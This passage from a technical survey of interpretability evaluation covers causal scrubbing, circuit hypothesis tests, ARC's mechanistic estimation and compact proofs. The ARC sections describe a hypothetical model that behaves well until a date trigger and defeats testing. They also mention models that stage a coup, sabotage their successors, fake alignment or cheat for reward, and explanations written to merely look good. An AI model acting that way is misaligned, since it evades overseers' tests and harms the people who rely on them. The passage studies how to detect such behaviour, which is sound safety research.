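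### Causal abstraction

Causal scrubbing belongs to a broader theory called causal abstraction. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the aim as explaining a complex system at a high level in a way that is consistent with its low-level causal structure. For a neural network, the high-level causal explanation is an algorithm with a few meaningful variables, and the low-level system is the network. In practice, researchers who study large models accept an approximate match.

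The basic experiment is an interchange intervention. In the three-number example, the input (5, 0, 7) gives yes because 5 is greater than 3. We replace A's activation with its value on (1, 2, 6), where the first number is not greater than 3, and make the same change to the corresponding variable in the algorithm. The algorithm now gives no. If the network also gives no, that supports the claim about A. If it still gives yes, the claim is wrong or incomplete.

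Causal scrubbing never makes this swap, because it only tests changes that should leave the behavior intact. The experiment that reversed the position and name signals in the indirect object identification circuit tested whether the behavior changed as predicted. When a reader suggested adding such tests to causal scrubbing, Redwood's researchers liked the idea but worried about pushing the network into states it never reaches on ordinary inputs, where a correct explanation of its ordinary behavior might fail. But a predicted change is less likely than no change to happen by accident, so the two kinds of test complement each other.

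*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the theory its most general form. It describes causal scrubbing, path patching, circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and several other methods in one mathematical language, with a definition of faithfulness that allows for degrees. This makes it easier to see when two methods test the same claim, but it doesn't supply the claim. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* notes that researchers still have to guess which mappings between algorithm and network to test, and that wrong guesses can miss real structure.

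### Statistical tests of published circuits

Causal scrubbing gives a score but no threshold for passing. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three common expectations about circuits into statistical tests with definite verdicts:

- **Equivalence:** on a random input, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit to win between 40% and 60% of the time.
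- **Independence:** once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
- **Minimality:** every connection in the circuit should matter more than connections added at random. The researchers add random paths to the circuit, remove one of the new connections at a time and record the effects for comparison.

They tested two circuits that programmers built into small transformers by hand and four that researchers discovered in trained models. The four discovered circuits perform induction, indirect object identification, the prediction of variable names in the documentation of Python code, and the completion of "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.

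| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object identification | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

The hand-built circuits are an important control because they show that a circuit can pass all three tests. Of the four discovered circuits, the two from toy models pass at least one test each, and the two from GPT-2 small pass none. The later-year circuit failed minimality by a large margin, since removing about half of its connections did not make it less faithful. The indirect object identification circuit also failed, with about 20% of its connections removable in this way.

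The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the model and ignores by how much, so a failure may reflect only a small difference. A circuit that is slightly worse on every input fails, while one that is much better on half of the inputs and much worse on the other half passes. A circuit also passes the equivalence and independence tests whenever the data do not show a violation, so a small dataset may miss a real one. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure how often this happens.

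They therefore added two easier tests that compare circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than random circuits 90% the size of the full model, and the other two were more faithful than random circuits 30% the size. Removing any of the four did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from the rest of the model. So the discovered circuits are clearly special parts of their networks, though none accounts for everything the model does on its task.

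### Errors that cancel

A false hypothesis can get a high score if its errors improve performance. In an example from the appendix to *Causal Scrubbing*, a model is asked for the value of a bit that it can't compute. Half of the questions are in easy mode, where a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. The rest are in hard mode, where a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. In either mode, "I don't know" earns 0. The model's best strategy is to guess in easy mode and say "I don't know" in hard mode, for an average of 0.25 points per question.

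Suppose someone claims that the model gives the right answer in hard mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each hard question with one that has the same output under this hypothesis. Half of the time, the replacement is an easy question on which the model happens to output the bit that is right for the hard one. The scrubbed model gets 10 points for it, so its average on hard questions rises from 0 to 5. Its average on easy questions drops from 0.5 to 0.25, but the overall average rises to about 2.6, more than ten times the original, because the hypothesis is false.

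In a milder, real case from the bracket study, splitting the input to the depth-checking head into several terms and drawing each from a different string raised the score from 77% to 84%. The researchers did not count this as an improvement, because mixing strings had only diluted the traces of imbalance that caused the errors.

They propose letting an adversary add detail to a hypothesis, which forbids some of the swaps. If the added detail changes the score a lot, the original hypothesis left out something important. In the guessing game, the adversary would forbid swaps between easy and hard questions, and the false gain would disappear. For the bracket network, the adversary would require all terms to come from the same string, which returns the score to 77%. This works when both sides describe the network with compatible graphs. The researchers did not know how to combine two hypotheses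 that divide the computation in incompatible ways, and suspected no efficient check could reject every false explanation.

Another suggestion is to compare outputs on each input instead of average losses. This would catch an explanation that gets the right average with the wrong outputs. But it would require researchers to explain random noise in the model's outputs, and it can still miss components that cancel each other out. If two components each add the same amount and a third subtracts it, an explanation that includes only one of the adding components reproduces the output exactly. GPT-2 small's name movers and negative name movers are arranged similarly.

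### Rare inputs and small samples

Even without cancellation, rare failures can have little effect on the average loss. In the earlier example, the model has a loss of 0.1 and the random baseline is 0.7. If the explanation fails on one input in 10,000, and the swaps add 10 to the loss there, the average loss rises by 0.001 and the share recovered falls by less than 0.2 percentage points. Redwood's researchers evaluated each bracket hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs, so by the 3/n rule they could easily have missed a type of input that makes up less than 0.15% of the data.

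The method also has difficulty with nearly unique inputs. Suppose only one text in the dataset contains a secret phrase that changes the model's behavior, and a hypothesis includes a component that detects the phrase. When the procedure looks for another input on which that component gives the same positive result, it finds only the original text. Swapping the text for itself changes nothing, so the claim about how the phrase works passes without being tested. Redwood Research lists this as a limitation of the method.

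Researchers can respond by building a dataset in which the rare case is common. The induction study did something similar by selecting texts that ended in tokens where induction tends to help, and the share recovered was lower when the researchers included all tokens. The bracket study left out deliberately difficult strings, on which the network struggled. Choosing a dataset this way is legitimate, but researchers can do it only for rare cases they already suspect.

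### Scores that depend on the ablation

The choice of replacement values can reverse a result. Shi and colleagues mostly replaced activations with values from a similar prompt with key words changed, for example from "1973" to "1901". With this method, disabling the whole model did less damage than disabling only the circuit, both on the task of predicting later years and on indirect object identification. This odd result disappeared when they set activations to zero instead. They conclude that a circuit's quality cannot be judged only by the damage from removing it. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller and colleagues (2024) likewise found that faithfulness scores change with the ablation method.

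Redwood argues that different ablations test different claims, so researchers should choose the ablation that matches their claim. Zeroing a module tests whether the model can do without it, while resampling tests whether the module carries information about the particular input. Researchers therefore have good reason to report the ablation method along with the score, and to be suspicious of a circuit that does well under only one method. Those who resample several supposedly irrelevant parts must still decide whether to take all the values from one input or from several, and the appendix describes both options as reasonable.

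### Several explanations that pass

Intervention tests can still leave incompatible explanations that fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux and colleagues, 2025) found several different circuits that pass the same test in one network. If the circuits imply different behavior on some inputs, the natural response is to test the network on those inputs. If they all imply the same behavior, it matters less which is right, at least for claims about that behavior.

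A more serious objection, made in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter et al., 2025), is that causal abstraction can match almost any algorithm to almost any network if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complex. A sufficiently powerful mapping can itself do the computation attributed to the network. Causal scrubbing usually assigns variables to particular heads or activations, which leaves less room for this, but it also lets researchers rewrite the network in any form that gives the same outputs. The causal scrubbing appendix acknowledges that the algorithm could always be replaced with a lookup table of its answers, and describes the method as a check on faithfulness that doesn't guarantee a mechanistic explanation.

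Defenders of causal abstraction can restrict the mapping, for instance to linear ones, but this restriction is an assumption about how networks store information, and it needs its own evidence. They can also fix the mapping on one set of inputs and test it on another, since a mapping that has only memorized the right answers should do badly on new inputs. Together these precautions make the test much harder to pass trivially, though neither makes the explanation unique.

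### The claim that a pass supports

Testers can measure a model's average loss on a dataset without any explanation, but an explanation that passes an intervention test also gives evidence about what information the model's output depends on. In the test of the bracket hypothesis that scored 93%, each run mixed activations from several strings, yet the network's loss was about 0.3, clearly better than the 0.57 of a constant guess. Much of the information classed as irrelevant under this hypothesis is therefore irrelevant on average for strings of that kind. The mixtures also included combinations of internal values that no string in the dataset produced, which gives some reason to expect the explanation to hold on new strings that combine familiar values in unfamiliar ways.

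It gives much less reason to expect this for inputs that push activations outside the range the researchers sampled, as a jailbreak might. A low average loss also doesn't put a useful limit on rare failures. Since loss can't be negative, an average scrubbed loss of 0.2 implies that at most 2% of scrubbed runs have a loss of 10 or more, but 2% would be far too high a rate for a serious harm. A pass therefore supports only the claim that, on inputs from the tested distribution, replacing what the explanation treats as irrelevant raises the average loss by about the measured amount.

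## The case for heuristic explanations that predict behavior

Intervention tests can easily miss rare failures. A proof would cover them, but it has to rule out every harmful coincidence in the weights. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) consider this too strict a standard for large networks. They want a formal argument that, unlike a proof, can rest on unproved assumptions. ARC has described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification.

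A heuristic explanation is an argument that predicts a network's behavior from its weights and makes its assumptions explicit. Unlike a circuit, it doesn't have to make sense to a person. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes explanations that may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because they are meant as input to an algorithm that computes a number from them.

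### The presumption of independence

The central assumption is that two quantities are unrelated unless someone has found a connection between them. If X and Y have known averages, the default guess for the average of their product is

E[XY] ≈ E[X] × E[Y]

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, point out that mathematicians already rely on assumptions of independence, especially when they study prime numbers. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, both are true with probability about 1/(ln N)². There should then be about N/(ln N)² pairs of twin primes below N, and infinitely many overall. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but most mathematicians believe it.

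The same reasoning predicts infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1, but 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive numbers is even. The heuristic argument gave the wrong answer a probability of 1. Christiano and colleagues therefore distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to connections that everyone has overlooked. The stated probabilities allow only for chance, as when a range that should contain one twin pair contains none.

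For twin primes, the known connections matter less. If x is an odd prime, x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. Other corrections then lower the estimate, leaving it about 30% above the original. Someone who knew only the first correction would double the original estimate and end up further from the best current one. Christiano and colleagues expect that, for any estimator, a valid argument will sometimes make an estimate worse.

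Heuristic arguments can also estimate probabilities for questions that no feasible number of test runs would help answer. One example is whether any 256-bit input makes SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles data into 256 bits, output all zeros. If the outputs behave like independent coin flips, each input has a 2^−256 chance of doing so. There are 2^256 inputs, so the chance that at least one of them works is about 1 − 1/e, or 63%.

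Christiano and colleagues want to turn heuristic reasoning into a program, which they call a heuristic estimator. It would take any number of arguments and always give its best guess, which further arguments could change, whereas a proof checker gives no verdict until it receives a valid proof. The estimator should respect proofs, ignore irrelevant arguments and presume independence when no argument connects two quantities. They list six such properties and knew of no estimator that had them all. They found informal heuristic reasoning widely applicable. From a random sample of Wikipedia's unsolved problems in number theory, they guessed that they could find convincing heuristic arguments for more than 75%, though they warn against taking this figure too seriously.

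### One hundred units

A made-up network of 100 units shows what a heuristic explanation has to include. Each unit takes an input that follows a standard bell curve, replaces it with zero if it is negative (an operation called ReLU), and multiplies the result by 0.1. The network's output is the sum of the 100 results, and an output above 8 counts as a failure.

The average of ReLU over a standard normal distribution is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, so the average output is 100 × 0.1 × 0.399 ≈ 3.99. This is true whether or not the inputs are independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages.

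The chance of a failure depends on whether the inputs are independent. If they are, high and low values mostly cancel, and the output has a standard deviation of only 0.58. The failure threshold is 6.9 standard deviations above the average, and a bell curve with this average and spread gives a failure rate of about 3 in a trillion. If all 100 inputs are instead the same variable z, the output is 10 × ReLU(z), which is above the threshold of 8 whenever z is above 0.8. That happens 21% of the time.

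An explanation could predict the average output perfectly in both cases without showing whether failures are common or almost impossible. To show that, it must include the correlation between the inputs. Even a crude calculation then works fairly well. With identical inputs, the standard deviation is 5.84, and a bell curve with that spread gives a failure rate of 25%, close to the true 21%.

The figure of 3 in a trillion is wrong too, even when the inputs are independent, because it also assumes that the sum follows a bell curve. ReLU removes low values but not high ones, so the sum has a longer tail on the high side. The actual chance is about 1 in a billion, roughly 300 times higher.

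### Why there should be an explanation to find

If harmful correlations could exist for no reason, the presumption of independence would be a poor basis for safety. ARC relies on what the mathematician Timothy Gowers calls the no-coincidence principle, which holds that an apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, if one digit made up much more than 10% of the digits of π, mathematicians would expect to find an explanation.

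The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025) discusses an apparent coincidence that turned out to be a real pattern. Primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave 1. Mathematicians understand heuristically why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong, unproved forms of the Riemann hypothesis. ARC hopes for something similar in neural networks, where a good explanation might be available long before a proof.

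ARC also proposed a version precise enough to be true or false. The post *amplifying the computational no coincidence conjecture* gives it in slightly weakened form. It concerns reversible circuits, which map strings of 3n bits to strings of 3n bits so that no two inputs share an output. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the outputs were random, each of these inputs would have a 2^−n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so about 2^n would do so. For n = 20 that is about a million, and a circuit with none would be an outrageous coincidence. According to the conjecture, a fast algorithm could recognize every such circuit if given the right advice, which serves as the explanation, but would reject most random circuits whatever the advice.

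Michael Winer applies the principle to neural networks in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Alignment Research Center, 2026), where he speaks for himself and not for ARC. If a trained network behaves very differently from what a good estimate for random networks predicts, some structure in its weights must be responsible. This is a philosophical assumption that has held up well in mathematics. It implies only that an explanation exists, and finding one for a large trained network may be far harder.

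### A rule against extrapolation

A mechanistic estimate quantifies some aspect of a model's behavior using its weights, without assuming that unseen cases resemble seen ones. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but Winer treats avoiding this assumption as a strict rule. Under this rule, researchers can't infer that a model's average loss is low because its loss was low on 100 random inputs, or that two neurons are correlated in general because they were correlated in 100 samples.

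The rule can give estimates that seem odd next to those from sampling. ARC's researchers imagine a network that takes n bits and outputs numbers, and an explanation that suggests only that its average output is 0. The estimator runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at about 1, but the mechanistic estimate is 100/2^n, because the runs determine the output for only 100 of the 2^n inputs and give no structural reason to change the estimate of 0 for the others. If the network does always output 1, ARC expects that this fact has a short explanation, and the estimator should not raise its estimate to 1 until it has that explanation.

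In this example the estimator does much worse than sampling, and ARC accepts that. Hilton (2025) gives the safety motivation in *Low probability estimation*, a talk about ARC's work. A model might check on every input whether the year is 2032 yet, behave perfectly if it isn't, and do something else entirely if it is. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they show it, but a capable model might detect other details that don't fit. The model would then pass every test only because it wasn't 2032 yet. An estimator that follows ARC's rule can't rely on those tests, so it has to determine what the check does.

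Hilton suggests a way to make this search easier. Testers may not be able to write an article convincing enough to trigger the bad behavior, but they could randomize the details they are unsure of, such as the president's name, and the resulting distribution may include a convincing article. An estimator that works from the weights could then detect a small probability of bad behavior without anyone finding the article that causes it.

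### Early estimates for small language models

ARC first tried to estimate such small probabilities in trained models in Wu and Hilton's experiments on rare tokens. Each method could use about as much computation as 100,000 runs of the model, usually too few runs for ordinary sampling to produce the token even once.

The method that splits the final activations into two parts and treats them as independent did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling, which doesn't explain the model. Importance sampling draws inputs from an altered distribution Q that makes the rare output more common. To correct for the change, it weights each input x that produces the rare output by D(x)/Q(x), the input's probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under Q. Wu and Hilton chose which inputs to make more likely using the model's gradients, which measure how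 small changes to the input affect the output.

These results were a limited setback for the idea that looking inside a model gives better estimates. Hilton acknowledges that the activation-splitting method uses only the last layer, so it hardly tests what a detailed explanation could do. He also expects importance sampling to fail in the worst cases. No search over inputs would find a trigger hidden behind a function like SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to run backward. ARC's researchers went back to simpler networks, where they could work out good methods mathematically.

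### Matching sampling

ARC also chose a more definite standard of success, the matching sampling principle. This is the conjecture that whenever someone can estimate a quantity by random sampling, some mechanistic estimator can do at least as well with the same amount of computation. Hilton says that ARC had previously tried to define good explanations by how many bits of surprise they remove, which is called surprise accounting, but found it hard to connect this definition to a use.

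In the first version that ARC gives, M is a network with weights θ, and π is an explanation roughly no longer than the weights. The estimator G has about as much time as it takes to run the network 1/ε² times, and it must satisfy

(G(θ, π, ε) − E[M(x)])² ≤ ε² × Var[M(x)]

The right-hand side is the expected squared error of an average over 1/ε² random samples. For ε = 0.01, the estimator has to be as accurate as an average over 10,000 samples.

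This version has a loophole, because the explanation could just state the answer. ARC closes it by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The estimator must then do well on average over random contexts, and a short explanation can't list the answers for all of them. A further version requires that a second algorithm can build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same time as training takes. That would double the computation needed for training, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

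ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that sampling is a blind search, and an estimator that uses the circuit's structure should be able to search better. Suppose a circuit takes 100 bits and outputs 0 or 1. A simple heuristic argument puts its average output at 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. About 10,000 random samples would reveal the difference. This could be because only the first 10 bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of the 1,024 ways to set them. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the other 90 bits are irrelevant. The estimator can then run all 1,024 cases and get the exact average with a tenth of the work.

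The principle is extremely bold as a claim about every possible network. It implies, for example, that an algorithm could estimate how often one chess program beats another without having them play any games. The evidence so far comes from much simpler problems. ARC first solved a few problems about random geometric regions, random logical formulas and random matrices, then moved on to networks with random weights.

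### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main method for these networks tracks summary statistics called cumulants from layer to layer. The first-order cumulants are the averages of the activations, and the second-order ones are their variances and covariances. Third-order cumulants measure how lopsided a distribution is, and higher orders describe further departures from a bell curve, for which every cumulant above the second order is zero. For two quantities, the definition gives

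E[XY] = κ(X) × κ(Y) + κ(X, Y)

where κ(X) and κ(Y) are the averages and κ(X, Y) is the covariance. The presumption of independence amounts to setting κ(X, Y) to zero. Cumulant propagation extends this idea by calculating all cumulants up to some order K and treating almost all of the rest as zero.

The calculation begins with the cumulants of the input distribution. Simple algebra describes exactly how multiplying by a layer's weights changes them. The ReLU step is harder, so the algorithm replaces the function with a sum of polynomials suited to normal distributions and drops the smaller terms. It repeats both steps for each layer, then reads off the average output.

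In the example with 100 units, an estimator that tracks only averages gets the right mean of 3.99 but can't distinguish independent inputs from related ones. Covariances show whether the inputs are related. When they are independent, adding the third-order cumulant to the standard formula raises the estimated failure rate from 3 in a trillion to about 3 in 100 billion, which is a large improvement but still about 30 times too low.

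*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple networks that alternate between multiplying by weights and applying a function such as ReLU. (This is Wilson Wu, not the Gabriel Wu of Wu and Hilton.) The weights are random and untrained, and the inputs follow a bell curve. Given the weights of a particular network, the algorithm must estimate its average output.

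The method suits random weights because, in a wide network, each activation before the ReLU step is a sum of many small, mostly unrelated contributions, so its distribution is close to a bell curve. Wu and colleagues prove that for a fixed number of layers, the average squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n^K, where n is the width. With a more compact way of storing the cumulants, the algorithm needs a factor of n less computation than sampling for the same accuracy, if the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions rather than the ReLU used in the experiments.

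### Results for wide random networks

For networks with 256 units per layer, Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion samples to establish the true averages, then compared each method's error for a given number of arithmetic operations. The best versions of the algorithm beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and around 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling once it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. The theory predicts that it would outperform sampling again in a wider network.

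Cumulant propagation is weak in deep networks because its error, unlike that of sampling, grows with each layer. It also does poorly in narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. Its advantage over sampling is smaller in actual running time, which Wu and colleagues attribute to inefficient code. The result with two and four layers is still impressive because random sampling, the standard way to measure a network's average behavior, is hard to beat.

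The results on rare outputs matter more for safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold, so that each output was 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, and the average output was the probability of exceeding 3. They tracked cumulants up to the third order and gave sampling a similar amount of compute, enough for 5,695 samples.

Sampling is worse than guessing zero once the true probability falls below 1 in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error under 30% for probabilities a hundred times lower, about 2 in a million. It outperformed every other method down to about 2 in 100 million. For rarer events, no method was much better than guessing zero.

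One of the competing methods sampled the average and spread of each value and then assumed a bell curve, which was also the mistake behind the estimate of 3 in a trillion. Most of its error came from ignoring the third and higher cumulants. Another method estimated the third cumulant from samples, which helped, but calculating it from the weights worked better.

Random networks haven't been trained, so they contain none of the structure that makes trained models useful or dangerous. ARC has made some progress on networks with one hidden layer in which training sets only the last layer of weights. It doesn't expect cumulant propagation to work there, because training can make the high-order cumulants large and the method leaves them out. ARC has also opened a public contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, to improve the algorithms for random networks.

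### How wrong an estimate can be

A mechanistic estimate has no equivalent of the 3/n rule, which bounds the failure rate after n random tests with no failures. Wu and colleagues' theorem concerns the error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee anything about a particular trained network.

ARC describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when a model's output meets three conditions. If each condition is met on one in a million inputs and the three are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is 10^−18, and a few million samples are enough to estimate it. But if a single trigger causes all three conditions to be met together, the chance is one in a million, and an estimate that assumes independence would be a trillion times too low. Samples that measure each condition separately can't distinguish the two cases.

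Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) propose a partial safeguard in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, arguing that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. If G(Y | π) is its estimate of Y given the argument π, its estimate of the remaining error, G(Y − G(Y | π) | π), should be zero. Otherwise, it is failing to use information it already has. An estimator can pass this test and still lack the argument that matters, just as the simple heuristic for primes omits the fact that one of x and x + 1 is even.

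A mechanistic estimate therefore supports a specific numerical prediction for inputs that nobody has tested, which an example circuit or an intervention test can't provide. The prediction depends on the estimate's assumptions, and if one of them fails, the method doesn't limit the error. Winer accepts that heuristic arguments can be wrong, but claims that whenever one fails, a better argument would explain the failure. To inform a deployment decision, someone would have to find that better argument before the decision is made.

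### From an estimate to a safer model

ARC intends to use its estimates during training, not only as a final check before release. In the plan Winer describes, researchers would detect structure as it forms in a model's weights and turn it into advice for a mechanistic estimator. The estimator would estimate the probability of a catastrophe, such as the model taking part in a coup or sabotaging the training of its successor. The researchers would then train the model to lower that estimate.

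A good estimate could help most in the last step. Ordinary training can correct only failures that occur in the samples. If a dangerous event has a probability of one in a billion, it may never occur during training, so the model would not learn to avoid it. If an estimate computed from the model's weights captured that risk, training could use it to make the event less likely without needing an example.

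Training a model to reduce the estimate could lower it either by making the model safer or by producing weights for which the estimate is wrong. Winer therefore writes that the estimator has to be robust against adversaries. Part of ARC's answer is to watch the training, because the finished weights may hide structure that was visible when it formed.

Wu and colleagues tried a small version of the last step. They trained a network with 8 units per layer to imitate a random network with 16, using mechanistic estimates of the error instead of samples. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suggest this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and training soon makes the weights less random.

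There has been less progress on the first step. Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial example of detecting structure and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

Real inputs are another difficulty, because nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. ARC therefore has to make an exception to its rule. Winer would allow researchers to learn the input distribution from samples, as long as they analyze the model mechanistically. He argues that training has optimized the model to look good, and perhaps to fool people, while nature has not been optimized in this way. This argument is reasonable for ordinary users but less convincing for people who write jailbreaks, since they choose their inputs to make the model fail.

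The plan also needs a precise definition of a catastrophe. A model that is smarter than the system checking its outputs might produce harmful outputs that look fine. ARC has hoped to handle such cases with mechanistic anomaly detection. If researchers understood why a model normally gets good results, they might notice when it gets a good result on some input by a different mechanism. This could expose a model that only pretends to be aligned, or one that earns a high score by cheating. According to Winer, nobody has stated the idea as a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone provided serious evidence for it. He lists anomaly detection as an optional part of the plan, and ARC has mostly put it aside while working on explaining why models perform well.

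## The case for formal proofs about trained networks

A heuristic estimate can be far too low if the weights contain a connection that nobody has noticed, but a proof can't go wrong in this way. If a proof establishes that a network answers correctly on a set of inputs, the network does so on all of them, including those that nobody has run and those that an adversary picks. People who want formal proofs about trained networks argue that nothing weaker supports a claim about every input in a set, because samples, intervention tests and estimates all leave room for a failure that nobody has seen.

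In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, Gross, who led the study of the four-number network, gave Filan two reasons for wanting proofs. First, a proof has to handle all the edge cases. Second, when AI systems are asked to explain other AI systems, a powerful one might learn to write explanations that merely look good. It can't fake a valid proof, and a checker can confirm the proof regardless of who or what found it.

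Proving a bound on performance by running every input is feasible only for tiny networks. Gross and colleagues therefore look for compact proofs, which bound a specific model's performance and take less computation to check than running every input. The length of a compact proof includes only the checking, not the work of finding the proof, which may take weeks of studying the network.

### A program and an argument

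Each proof in the study has two parts. The first is a program C that reads a network's weights and computes a number. The second is a mathematical argument Q, which shows that this number never exceeds the network's true average score:

C(M′) ≤ E[ f(l, M′(t)) ], for every model M′ of the given architecture

To get a theorem about one trained network, the researchers run C on its weights. If C returns 0.95, the network's accuracy is at least 95%. The full proof is Q plus a record of that run. The record is by far the longer part, so the researchers use its length as the length of the proof.

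Q covers all possible weights, so a mistaken explanation can't make the theorem false. If the researchers had mistakenly designed C for a network that attends to smaller numbers, when the real one attends to larger numbers, C would still return a true bound, though probably one too low to be useful. This protection, which causal scrubbing lacks, is probably the best feature of the two-part design.

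A program that returns 0 without reading the weights gives a valid but vacuous lower bound on the network's accuracy. A program that runs the network on every input gives the exact accuracy. Between these extremes, a program can run the network on half of the inputs and count the other half as wrong, which gives a bound of up to 50%. Jason Gross described this to Filan as the baseline for a proof that uses no understanding of the network, since the bound grows only in proportion to the computation. Knowledge of the mechanism is useful to the extent that it improves on this baseline.

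### Assuming the worst about the remainder

A program that does less work than running the network on every input has to skip part of the computation. Pessimal ablation uses the worst case for whatever the program skipped.

Suppose that on some input, the explained part of a network scores the right answer 3 points above the next-highest answer, and the rest of the network can change each score by at most 1 point. In the worst case, the right answer loses a point and the next-highest answer gains one. The right answer still leads by 1 point, so the proof certifies that the network answers correctly on this input.

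Now suppose that the available argument that takes the least computation shows only that the remainder moves each score by at most 2 points. The worst case becomes 3 − 2 − 2 = −1, so the proof has to count the input as wrong, even though the network hasn't changed. The remainder might never move a score by more than 0.01 on any input, but the proof can use only the limit that someone has established.

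Tighter bounds usually take more computation, and calculating the remainder exactly on each input would take as much as running the full network. Designing such a proof well means deciding which parts of the network to compute exactly and which to bound with less computation.

### How the four-number network finds the largest number

Gross and colleagues call their task Max-of-K and use K = 4 in the main experiments. They chose four because it was the largest K for which they could also run the network on every input for comparison. The network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP, and it represents each number as a list of 32 values. It was trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones, so most of its right answers are on inputs it never saw in training.

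The network computes its answer at the last position, which gives the last number in the sequence a special role. The researchers split the computation into three paths:

- **Attention** favors larger numbers, almost regardless of what the last number is. This one pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest in the table of attention strengths.
- **Copying** favors each number that receives attention as the answer, typically by about 22 points over any other. This fails for numbers below about 7, but they matter only when all four numbers are that small, which is true of roughly 0.01% of sequences.
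- **The direct path** carries the last number straight to the output without attention. Its contributions are only about 2.5 points in size.

The researchers developed this account through ordinary interpretability work on one network, then confirmed it with summary statistics for all 151. To turn it into a theorem, they had to cover 16.8 million sequences without running the network on each one.

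### Cutting down the cases

The network gets the sequence 10, 25, 40, 7 wrong if some other answer, say 41, scores higher than the correct answer, 40. Because attention produces a weighted average, this happens only if a certain sum is positive. Ignoring the small effects of position, the sum has one term for each number in the sequence. Each term depends on how much attention its number attracts and how much attending to that number favors 41 over 40.

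The sum for 10, 25, 40, 7 is then halfway between the sums for 10, 10, 40, 7 and 25, 25, 40, 7. If both of those sums are negative, the original sum is too. A network that is right on the two simpler sequences must therefore be right on the original, so the program never has to run the network on the original. To account for position, the program assumes the least favorable order of the numbers.

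The same reasoning works for any sequence, so the program needs to consider only sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. These three can combine in about 87,000 ways, each with a few possible numbers of copies. The program also calculates the tables for the three paths in advance, so checking each case takes much less computation than running the network. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the computation it requires grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

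The cubic proof uses surprisingly little of the explanation. Jason Gross told Filan that it needs only the insight that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single token, and that everything else can be treated as error. The proof doesn't use the fact that attention rises steadily with size.

A proof that needs less compute has to avoid checking every combination of three numbers, and it does so by using the fact that numbers well below the largest get little attention, whatever the last number is. The sub-cubic proofs therefore treat all of these small numbers as a group and assume that the sequence contains whichever of them would do the most damage. For the direct path, they similarly find which last number makes it most harmful and assume that number throughout.

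Numbers just below the largest in a sequence get too much attention for this to work, so the program counts any sequence with such a number as wrong. A program that did this whenever a smaller number came within 4 of the largest would count about 23% of all sequences as wrong before checking anything.

### The mean-and-difference step

The sub-cubic proofs also lose accuracy whenever the program adds two quantities that depend on the same number but considering them together would take too much computation. Suppose the shared number is either A or B. The first quantity is 10 for A and 2 for B. The second is between −7.5 and −6.5 for A, and between 0.5 and 1.5 for B, depending on something else in the sequence. The smallest possible total is 2.5 in both cases, but adding the smallest value of each quantity separately gives −5.5, because it combines the 2 from B with the −7.5 from A.

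If the program takes the minimum of each quantity separately, it gets 2 − 7.5 = −5.5. That total can't occur, because it requires the shared number to be B in the first quantity and A in the second. But because the total is negative, the proof can't certify the input.

The solution is to split the second quantity into its mean for each value of the shared number and the difference from that mean. The means are −7 for A and 1 for B. The program adds each mean to the first quantity, which gives 3 in both cases. The difference can lower this by at most 0.5, so the bound is 2.5, which is exact in this example. The split works well when a quantity varies a lot with the shared number and only a little with everything else. The researchers knew from studying the network which quantities behave this way.

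### Bounds and their cost

Gross and colleagues tested 102 proof strategies on the 151 networks: the brute-force proof, which runs the network on every input, the cubic proof, and 100 variants of the sub-cubic proof. The table gives averages for the most informative strategies.

| Proof | Bound on accuracy | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|
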